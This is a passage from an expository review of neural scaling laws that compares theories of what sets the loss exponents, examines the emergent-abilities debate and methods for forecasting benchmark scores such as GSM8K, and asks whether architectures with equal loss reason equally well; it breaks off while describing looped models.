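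Cagnetta et al. estimated γ from the losses of trained networks because long sequences are too varied for direct counting. γ might therefore reflect the networks rather than the text, but this objection is fairly weak, since transformers, Mamba and a model that looks up matching passages in the training text all gave consistent curves. A more serious gap is that Cagnetta et al. compared the predicted exponent only with learning curves from transformers.

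The usable context in these tests also reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models process passages of 100,000 tokens or more. In WikiText, the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change once a network has enough data to use longer contexts.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory assumes that the network makes good use of the context within its reach, which depends on the architecture. If the network learns to do so too slowly, that slower rate sets the exponent. They expect this in shallow networks, and suggest that deep transformers, state-space models and perhaps convolutional networks share an exponent but have different coefficients. They also mention artificial data on which convolutional networks do better than the theory allows, so an architecture could have a larger exponent even if text statistics explain the power law.

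### Fixed exponents from the network

The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that general features of current networks fix the exponents and that the details of the data mainly affect the coefficients. Its argument combines three mechanisms from earlier papers, one each for training time, width and depth.

The mechanism for training time involves the softmax, which converts a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the network has to score that token far above the others.

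Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, work out how fast that can happen. Call the spread of the scores s. When s is large, the remaining loss comes mostly from cases where the top scores nearly tie, and the share of such cases shrinks as 1/s. The loss is then proportional to 1/s, and its slope with respect to s to 1/s². Gradient descent changes s at a rate proportional to that slope, so

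ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

where τ is training time, the number of steps weighted by the learning rate. The larger the spread becomes, the weaker the signal to increase it further.

This derivation applies only to peaked distributions, and only while s is large but still well short of its target. If many outcomes are about equally likely, the loss curve looks more like exponential decay. In small experiments within those limits, Liu et al. found an exponent of about 1/3 with and without power-law structure in the data, and again for a network that classified handwritten digits. Liu and Gore fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Attention also uses a softmax, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that any softmax approaching a peaked distribution can add its own term with an exponent of 1/3.

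The power law in width comes from superposition. A network of width m represents each token or concept as a direction in m-dimensional space. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) therefore expect the loss from this interference to fall as 1/m, and they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of language models.

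The data can still set the width exponent in Liu et al.'s simplified model. If the network represents only the most frequent concepts, the exponent depends on the frequencies, as in the quanta account. It also depends on them if the network represents every concept but the frequencies are extremely skewed. Liu et al. think neither condition holds for current language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. It would be better to test whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the statistics of the features.

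Depth reduces error by averaging. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the middle layers in the Pythia models it examined made similar small corrections to the running result. If the errors of these layers are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. A fit to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The depth estimate is compatible with 1, but also with quite different values.

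Liu et al. suspect that the averaging comes partly from residual connections, which make each layer add to the previous result instead of replacing it. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks for the cause in attention. It notes that in earlier theory, which used a simplified linear attention, the power law in depth came from a power law in the data. An architecture whose layers built on one another might have a different depth exponent.

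### From three exponents to C^(−1/6)

Adding the three terms to the irreducible loss gives

L = E + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, loss is lowest at a fixed ratio of width to depth, so m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3). The sum of the two size terms then falls as N^(−1/3). If every training step uses new text and the learning-rate schedules are comparable, the amount of data D grows in proportion to the training time τ, and the time term falls as D^(−1/3).

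With C ≈ 6ND, the best split makes N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Each term then falls as

(C^(1/2))^(−1/3) = C^(−1/6)

so ten times the compute removes about 32% of the reducible loss. This is close to what Hoffmann's equation gives. Its compute exponent is 0.154 with the printed constants and 0.178 with the 2024 refit, and 1/6 lies between them.

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients and the floor to three sets of transformer runs. In Pythia, the time term fitted all eight models well. The width and depth terms were less certain, because Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models and had only six to estimate two coefficients and a floor.

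Hoffmann's runs cover more shapes, and all three terms fitted them once Liu and Gore had excluded runs with too little training. The best width was about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raised the reducible loss by less than 5%, consistent with Kaplan's finding that shape hardly matters. In Farseer, a large set of runs from 2025, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so their effects can't be separated. The combined N^(−1/3) and D^(−1/3) terms fitted those runs well. In both Farseer and Hoffmann's data, the best loss at each compute budget followed C^(−1/6).

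These are good fits, but other exponents may fit as well. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in Hoffmann's data separately, most of the data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. A bigger limitation is that all three sets consist of transformers with a softmax output, trained mainly on human text. An exponent of 1/3 in all of them could come from the softmax or from the text.

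### Power laws without power-law data

If power laws in the loss came only from power laws in the data, they should disappear when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks. They made a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined by about 50,000 randomly placed links, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. They trained small transformers to predict the next node. Neither the number of links per node nor the correlations along the walk follow a power law.

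The loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fit better than exponential curves, with squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. On a graph with 1,000 nodes, the exponents were 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data.

These values don't fit any of the accounts neatly. The task amounts to learning a table of probabilities. Counting the moves would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly with more data than a counting program would. Their data exponent is also far from 1/3. Liu and Gore could reply that the distribution is not very peaked, since about 13 next nodes are equally likely at each step. Barkeshli et al. suggest that power laws might develop inside the network even when the data have none.

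In a second experiment they simplified language in stages. The simplest sequences came from a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Others came from transformers with one or two layers that had learned from web text, and the most complex were the web text itself. Two-layer transformers then learned to predict each kind. The last column shows what the quanta formula, a/(a+1), would give for data based on the measured parameter exponent:

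| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent by the quanta formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| One-layer transformer's output | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Two-layer transformer's output | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Web text, standard parameterization | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In the first four rows, the parameter exponent falls by almost half between bigrams and web text, although the network type and training setup stay the same. This counts against the strict claim that the exponents are fixed. Because these networks grew only in width, their parameter exponents shouldn't be compared with 1/3, but a fixed width exponent should still have made them about equal across those rows. However, the networks were small, and Liu and Gore claim their exponents only for large, well-trained ones. The data exponent varied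 much less, but it was above 1/3 throughout, and the quanta formula underestimated it in every row.

The last row shows that the exponent also depends on something besides the data. Parameterization here means the rules for adjusting initial parameter values and learning rates as a network gets wider. The first four rows use a newer set of rules, and the last uses the conventional ones. The parameter exponent on web text differs by 0.15 between the two sets, even though the choice of rules has nothing to do with language. The runs in the last row also used longer passages and larger batches, so the rules may not account for all of the difference, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

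### Telling the accounts apart

The four accounts make different predictions:

| Account | For a new architecture | For data other than human text |
|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues: dimension | Same exponent if the network interpolates smoothly | Smaller exponent for data of higher dimension |
| Michaud and colleagues: quanta | Same exponent if it learns skills in order of frequency | Larger exponent if skill frequencies are more skewed |
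| Cagnetta and colleagues: text statistics | Same data exponent if it quickly learns to use the context within reach | γ/(2β), measured on the new data |
| Liu and Gore: fixed exponents | Same exponents if it keeps the softmax, superposition and averaging across layers | Same exponents if outcomes are peaked and feature frequencies not too skewed |

All four predict no change in the exponent for many plausible designs. Liu and Gore expect that looped models and models that use only some of their parameters for each token will keep the current exponents and differ only in their coefficients. So if a new architecture has nearly the same exponent as the transformer, as the xLSTM does, that is weak evidence about the cause.

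The clearest numerical disagreement is over the exponent for data, which is 0.14 to 0.19 when predicted from text statistics and 1/3 when predicted from the softmax argument. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe early training, when a network's predictions are still fairly flat, and that the softmax determines the exponent later. But the figures aren't directly comparable. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, which lowers the exponent, sometimes by more than half. They also measured how the loss depends on the amount of text when compute is not a constraint, while the softmax argument concerns the number of training steps, so each figure could be right for what it describes.

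An experiment could separate the effects of the number of training steps and the amount of distinct text by varying them independently. Liu and Gore think further steps on the same text may keep lowering the loss once the dataset is large and varied enough. On Cagnetta's account, a network can't learn to use connections too faint to detect in its sample, however long it trains.

A more decisive experiment would change the data and keep the network the same. Researchers can construct artificial languages in which γ and β vary independently, and could keep the next-token distributions equally peaked across them. If the data exponent followed γ/(2β) across languages, the cause would lie in the data. If it stayed at 1/3, the softmax would be the better explanation.

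The reverse experiment would keep the text and remove the softmax. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network could choose the next token through a hierarchy of categories instead of producing one distribution over the whole vocabulary, and that this could fundamentally change the scaling. Attention also uses a softmax, so a state-space model with this kind of output would be a cleaner test than a transformer. The accounts based on data predict that the exponent would stay the same, provided the new network learns well.

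The old LSTM's shallow slope is hard for both views to explain, because the LSTM learned from the same text as the transformer and also had a softmax output. Cagnetta's theory can explain the slope if LSTMs are too slow to exploit the context available to them. If Liu and Gore's formula applies to LSTMs at all, the slope could instead be due to their fixed depth. Gundlach et al. gave their LSTMs a single layer at every size, so the depth term would never have shrunk, and the loss would have levelled off above the transformer's floor. Training LSTMs that gain layers as they grow would help distinguish these explanations.

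## Whether lower loss means better performance on reasoning tasks

Predicting reasoning performance from a scaling law requires a rule for converting loss into test scores, whatever determines the law's exponent. Such a rule is easiest to look for among models that share an architecture, training data and tokenizer and differ only in scale. Even among these models, the conversion is less direct than it seems.

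### Many steps and few tokens

Suppose a problem takes k steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p^k. For ten steps, that is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99.

If each step is a single token with loss ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ) and the success rate is e^(−kℓ). In this invented example, the loss per step falls as 1/x^0.3, where x is training compute:

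| Compute x | Loss per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.251 | 78% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 73% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 98% | 92% | 73% |

The loss follows one smooth power law throughout. But on a test of 100 twenty-step problems, the model would get zero or one right at x = 100 and about 28 right at x = 10,000, which would look like a sudden new ability. If the problems were four times as long, the model would need about 100 times the compute to get the same number right.

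In practice, reasoning steps aren't independent. A model may notice a mistake and fix it, or its mistakes may cluster in a few hard problems. If it gets every step right on 90% of ten-step problems and every step wrong on the rest, its per-step accuracy p is still 0.9, but it solves 90% of the problems instead of the 35% expected if steps were independent.

The loss in a scaling law is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large improvement in reasoning. Suppose 1% of tokens involve reasoning, and a model's loss on them falls from 2 nats to 1 while its loss on everything else stays the same. The average falls by only 0.01 nats. But the probability the model gives each correct reasoning token rises from about 14% to 37%, and its chance of predicting five such tokens correctly in a row rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150. That drop in average loss is smaller than the random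 variation between Kaplan et al.'s training runs, so it would be very hard to detect.

Average loss can still be a good guide to reasoning performance within a model family. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution. If loss on worked solutions does the same, average loss will track loss on the reasoning tokens, even though those tokens contribute little to the average. But this correlation depends on the training data, and changing the data can break it.

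### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models performed at chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that extrapolating from small models could not predict such abilities. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score jumped. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting only above about 10^23 FLOP.

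GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But greater scale was enough without that change, since PaLM, a Google model that also predicted text from left to right, later beat chance on the test with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

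Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring could explain some of the sudden jumps in performance, since a test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for getting closer. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks.

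Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the scoring argument more forcefully, using the p^k calculation. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is false, but it reproduced the general shape of the published curves. They also tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As model size increased, accuracy jumped, but edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer are wrong, improved smoothly on the same outputs. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

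The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out a weakness in their statistical test for emergence. The test divides the total rise in a score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the jump at the end. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where it considers the choice of metric an inadequate explanation for emergence.

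Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb.

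Du and colleagues also tried continuous measures for MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct answer was also flat while loss was above the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve as loss fell towards the threshold, as it had in one of the 2023 experiments. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75 on every question, and the models with loss above the threshold did no better than that. Their scores improved because they spread probability more evenly across the wrong answers, without getting better at identifying the right one.

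Scoring rules therefore probably explain much of the jump in arithmetic, where an answer needs several correct digits, but not all of the jump in exams, where an answer is a single letter. How much they explain on GSM8K is unclear. Its problems require multi-step solutions, so the p^k argument should apply, but Du et al. used continuous measures only on the exams. The threshold of 2.2 nats is also specific to their tokenizer and training text, so it can't be used to predict when a model trained on other data will start to solve GSM8K problems.

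On multiple-choice tests, converting loss into accuracy can weaken the correlation with training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step of this conversion in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

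A model's loss on the correct answer can fall without improving its score, because the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Suppose scaling up a model doubles its probability for the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but also raises its probability for a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need scaling laws for the wrong answers.

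### How often task scores follow a law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined Gadre and colleagues' 2024 results on 46 tasks. The models were transformers of different sizes, trained on several collections of text. Lourie et al. counted a task as predictable if its score fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden rise.

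Scale can still help on the 61% of tasks without a trend that forecasters can extrapolate. Performance does improve on tasks with a sudden rise, and it may improve on noisy ones. The result also applies to individual tasks, and Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends when they averaged over many.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trends depended on seemingly minor details. They compared results on ten tasks with those from a second project that used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction with scale in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

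The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Lourie et al. caution that both projects may share unknown biases, and that better methods might make task-level forecasts more reliable.

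### Forecasting scores without the loss

The main reply came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the loss altogether and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

The p^k example leads to the same equation. If −log p falls as a/C^α, then −log p^k is ka/C^α, so adding steps raises the coefficient but does not change the exponent α. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing scored zero.

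Krajewski and colleagues trained transformers with up to 17 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 tests. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 5.6 on GSM8K, the largest error. A more flexible equation with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points, though it did better on half of the tests. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting the loss first, then using it to predict the score, adds a second source of error.

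These forecasts are good, but Krajewski et al. fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and extrapolated less than one order of magnitude. Their method can predict how a score will continue to rise, but not when it will start to rise, which is the harder problem at issue in the emergence dispute.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with the flat part of the curve by making the test easier. They show a small model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and vary the amount of help, H. With enough help, many models that normally score close to zero begin to solve problems, and their scores rise smoothly. One equation then describes compute and help together:

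score = B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and A and B set the upper and lower limits. A separate floor keeps the score from falling below that of the weakest models. In the equation, help substitutes for compute at a fixed rate. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

They tested this on Delphi, an openly published series of transformers trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted that score to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of models with further training, on GSM8K and two harder tests, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

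That is a large improvement on the hardest part of the problem, but the method requires worked solutions, and the Delphi forecast also required repeated training runs and a stronger model with the same tokenizer. When most compute budgets had only the original run, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi was also the only series in the study that its developers had built for scaling experiments, with a single data recipe.

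Worked solutions can also provide a measure closer to the reasoning than average loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran each model on expert solutions and measured its predictions at each token, for example by checking whether the expert's token was the model's top prediction. They gave more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model's prediction was uncertain. These measures had about half the error of existing methods when forecasting scores later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

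Patel et al. also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult tests. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert model's own probabilities, did no better, at 0.33. A combination of the token-level measures reached 0.81 on tests that they hadn't used to choose it. One would expect this gap if reasoning depends on a small share of tokens. However, the comparison mixes model families and post-training methods, so the 0.36 doesn't show how well loss predicts scores within one family.

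### Reasoning over knowledge graphs

Researchers can also build a task that lets them control the amount of reasoning required. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style transformers on knowledge graphs, collections of facts that each link two things by a relation. Some facts follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers withheld some of the facts that follow from others and asked each model to pick the missing item from ten options without writing out any steps. In the main experiments, they replaced all the names with random numbers, so the wording gave no clues.

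On a real graph with 310,116 facts, the training loss fell steadily as the models grew. The loss on withheld facts fell at first but rose again for the larger models when training was long. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting. When they kept the best checkpoint from each run, larger models could match the best result but weren't needed to reach it.

This doesn't contradict the usual scaling laws, which describe loss on new text when training data are plentiful. At 1,024 facts per update, 10,000 updates make about 33 passes through a graph of this size, while the runs used to fit Hoffmann's equation made less than one pass through their data.

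Wang et al.'s more original result is that the best model size, meaning the smallest that reaches the best score, rises roughly linearly with the complexity of the graph. They measured complexity by multiplying the information a random walk through the graph yields per step by the number of items in the graph. The best size grew by about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The line, fitted to artificial graphs, also came close to the best size for the real graph. An earlier study found that models can memorize about 2 bits per parameter, roughly 250 times as much, but it measured information differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder reasoning is than memorization.

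This scaling law for a reasoning task looks quite different from the law for loss, because beyond a certain size, which depends on the data, more parameters do not improve performance. It is unknown how far the law extends beyond transformers. The argument that a model of this size is sufficient depends on the model using attention to look up facts, and Wang et al. leave tests on state-space models to future work. The task also excludes written reasoning, which current models use to solve most hard problems.

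A similar plateau appears in drug design. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, trained transformers on molecules written as text. As the models grew from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, their loss on new data fell from 54.1 to 45.0 bits per molecule. But after further training to design molecules with particular properties, the largest models did little better than the one with 5 million parameters. Designing molecules isn't the same as reasoning, and each model had a limited number of attempts. Still, a forecaster relying on the smooth loss curve would have expected gains that didn't come.

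### What a loss forecast says about GSM8K

Du et al.'s results suggest that models trained on the same data score about the same on GSM8K when they reach the same loss. A developer with a reliable forecast of the next model's loss can therefore estimate its score if another model trained on that data has already reached that loss. Lourie and colleagues also rely on this correspondence in their 2026 work on small networks, but they regard forecasts of task scores as unreliable. These positions are compatible because models with equal loss can have equal abilities without anyone knowing in advance which abilities a lower loss will bring.

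If the forecast loss is lower than any model in the family has reached, the developer can expect the score to rise, provided the family is already above chance. To put a number on the rise, the developer has to fit a second curve to test scores. The errors below are for GSM8K, and all of these methods predict the score from compute, without using loss:

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Error |
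|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, runs above chance only | up to 6.7 times | 5.6 points on average |
| Standard curve, Delphi models up to 10^22 FLOP | 10 times | 12 points too low |
| Standard curve, Delphi models up to 10^20 FLOP | 1,000 times | 13 points too low |
| Hinted law, Delphi models up to 10^20 FLOP | 1,000 times | within 3 points |

The true Delphi score was 25.9%, so an error of 12 or 13 points means the standard curves predicted only about half of it. A forecast based on predicted loss would add the uncertainty of the loss curve, which can matter a lot for long solutions. In the p^k example with 20 steps, a loss 0.02 nats per step higher than expected cuts a predicted success rate of 50% to about 34%.

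None of these errors includes the effect of changing the training data. Krajewski et al.'s largest models used at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half as much as the largest Delphi model. Yet their GSM8K scores, inferred from their absolute and relative errors, were very roughly 58%, more than twice Delphi's. This is probably in large part because a tenth of their training text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning. Later reinforcement learning can also change the score without any change in the pretraining loss.

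## Whether different architectures with the same loss reason equally well

Changing the training text can change a model's reasoning scores without visibly changing its average loss. If changing the architecture can do the same, a formula fitted on transformers to predict scores from loss won't work for other networks. The best evidence that it does work for other networks comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training. The training text largely determined how a model's loss on general text related to its loss on test questions. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, made little difference.

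### One curve for Llama and Mamba

Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted a loss-to-loss law, a shifted power law that relates a model's losses on two datasets:

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on a test. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that a model trained on a given text could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The equation follows from two ordinary scaling laws. Suppose the reducible loss falls with compute C as A/C^a on the general text and as B/C^b on the test. Solving the first law for C and substituting into the second eliminates compute and gives κ = b/a and K = B/A^(b/a). One architecture can therefore need far more compute than another and still follow the same curve, as long as the two have the same test loss whenever they have the same loss on general text.

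Mayilvahanan et al. tested what moves the curve by changing one part of the training setup at a time, retraining the network from scratch and checking whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They fitted each curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, while changing the model size, passage length or optimizer settings had almost no effect.

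They also compared Llama-style transformers of 417 million parameters with Mamba models of 421 million after about 8 billion tokens. The test columns give the loss on the correct answer to questions from MMLU, ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage):

| Training text | Network | Loss on that text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
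| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 3.23 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 |

On MMLU, the choice of training text changes the loss by about 3 nats, and the choice of architecture changes it by at most 0.3. Architecture can have a larger effect on ARC-Easy. When both networks are trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Mamba's loss is 0.46 nats lower than Llama's. That is over 40% of the difference in loss between Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu and Mamba trained on C4. Neither network has a consistent advantage across the table.

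Lourie and colleagues generalize this finding in their 2026 study of small networks. They propose a "perplexity-capability correspondence," in which models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. If this holds, a researcher choosing between two architectures could pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute.

The researchers checked the principle on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they normalize signals between layers. Accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both versions on ARC-Easy and several other tests. This is a fairly easy check to pass, because both networks are transformers and the researchers chose tests on which small models already do better than chance.

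### What these tests could detect

Mayilvahanan et al.'s tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, and none requires a long chain of dependent steps. The networks they trained at length had about 420 million parameters or fewer, although they also included some published models and very early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured loss on the correct answer, which can fall without the model choosing that answer more often.

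Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, yet the power law described its loss there well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see this as an advantage of loss-to-loss laws, because these laws can describe a model before its accuracy becomes informative. But it also means the fit on ARC-Challenge doesn't show how well Mamba answers the questions.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to most comparisons of architectures after training on web text. It finds that even models with 8 billion parameters score near random on reasoning tasks. The models it tests have barely learned two-hop reasoning, which means combining two facts, such as who someone's teacher was and where that teacher was born. If two architectures score within a point of each other under these conditions, the experiment may not be able to distinguish them. Average benchmark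 scores also hid differences in retrieval that appeared once the prompt included just 500 tokens of background text.

An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained several architectures on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, did very well on knowledge tasks but worse on reasoning tasks. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in the Olmo hybrid, reasoned better than Mamba2 and sometimes beat a Llama-style transformer. Gaps between architectures on these tasks could be as large as 90% versus 5%.

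These results don't directly contradict the correspondence, because they compare architectures with equal amounts of training rather than equal loss on the same text. They do make similar scores on ordinary benchmarks weaker evidence that two architectures reason equally well.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Tay and colleagues provide a more direct challenge. After pretraining their ten architectures on the same web text, they fine-tuned each model for 100,000 steps on three sets of language-understanding tasks: GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. Their results include several models with the same pretraining loss but very different scores:

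| Model | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |
| Transformer, base | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions, XL | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

The Mixer scores about 29 points lower than the transformer on GLUE despite having the same loss and almost four times as many parameters. The large version of ALBERT, which uses the same parameters in every layer, has a lower loss than the small version (2.20 versus 2.36 nats), but its SQuAD score is 27.3, compared with 77.1 for the small version.

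Tay and colleagues suggest that some of the failures arose because many SuperGLUE tasks require the encoder to compare two pieces of text, which is easy with attention but not with convolutions. Such comparisons may matter much less for predicting web text. The fine-tuning recipe could also have contributed by failing to bring out useful information in the network. Mayilvahanan et al. tested their models without fine-tuning, so both studies' results could be correct for what they measured.

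Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, even within one architecture. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained networks on filling in hidden tokens until the loss had almost reached this minimum. Further training still improved results on later classification tasks, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. Networks trained in the standard way also did better than networks trained with an extra objective designed to harm these results without raising the loss.

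Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the training algorithm. Among solutions with the same loss, the algorithm tends to drift towards flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, and these did better on the later tasks. The experiments used simplified text and simple classification, and the effect was clearest near the minimum loss, which models of real text are far from reaching. The experiments therefore show that models with the same loss can perform differently on later tasks, but not how often this happens in practice.

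### Looped models

Looped models are the most interesting test of the correspondence, because their designers separate two things that normally grow together, the number of parameters and the number of successive computations. In a typical design:

1. The first few layers turn each token of the text into a list of numbers and process it.
2. A middle block of layers updates these lists.
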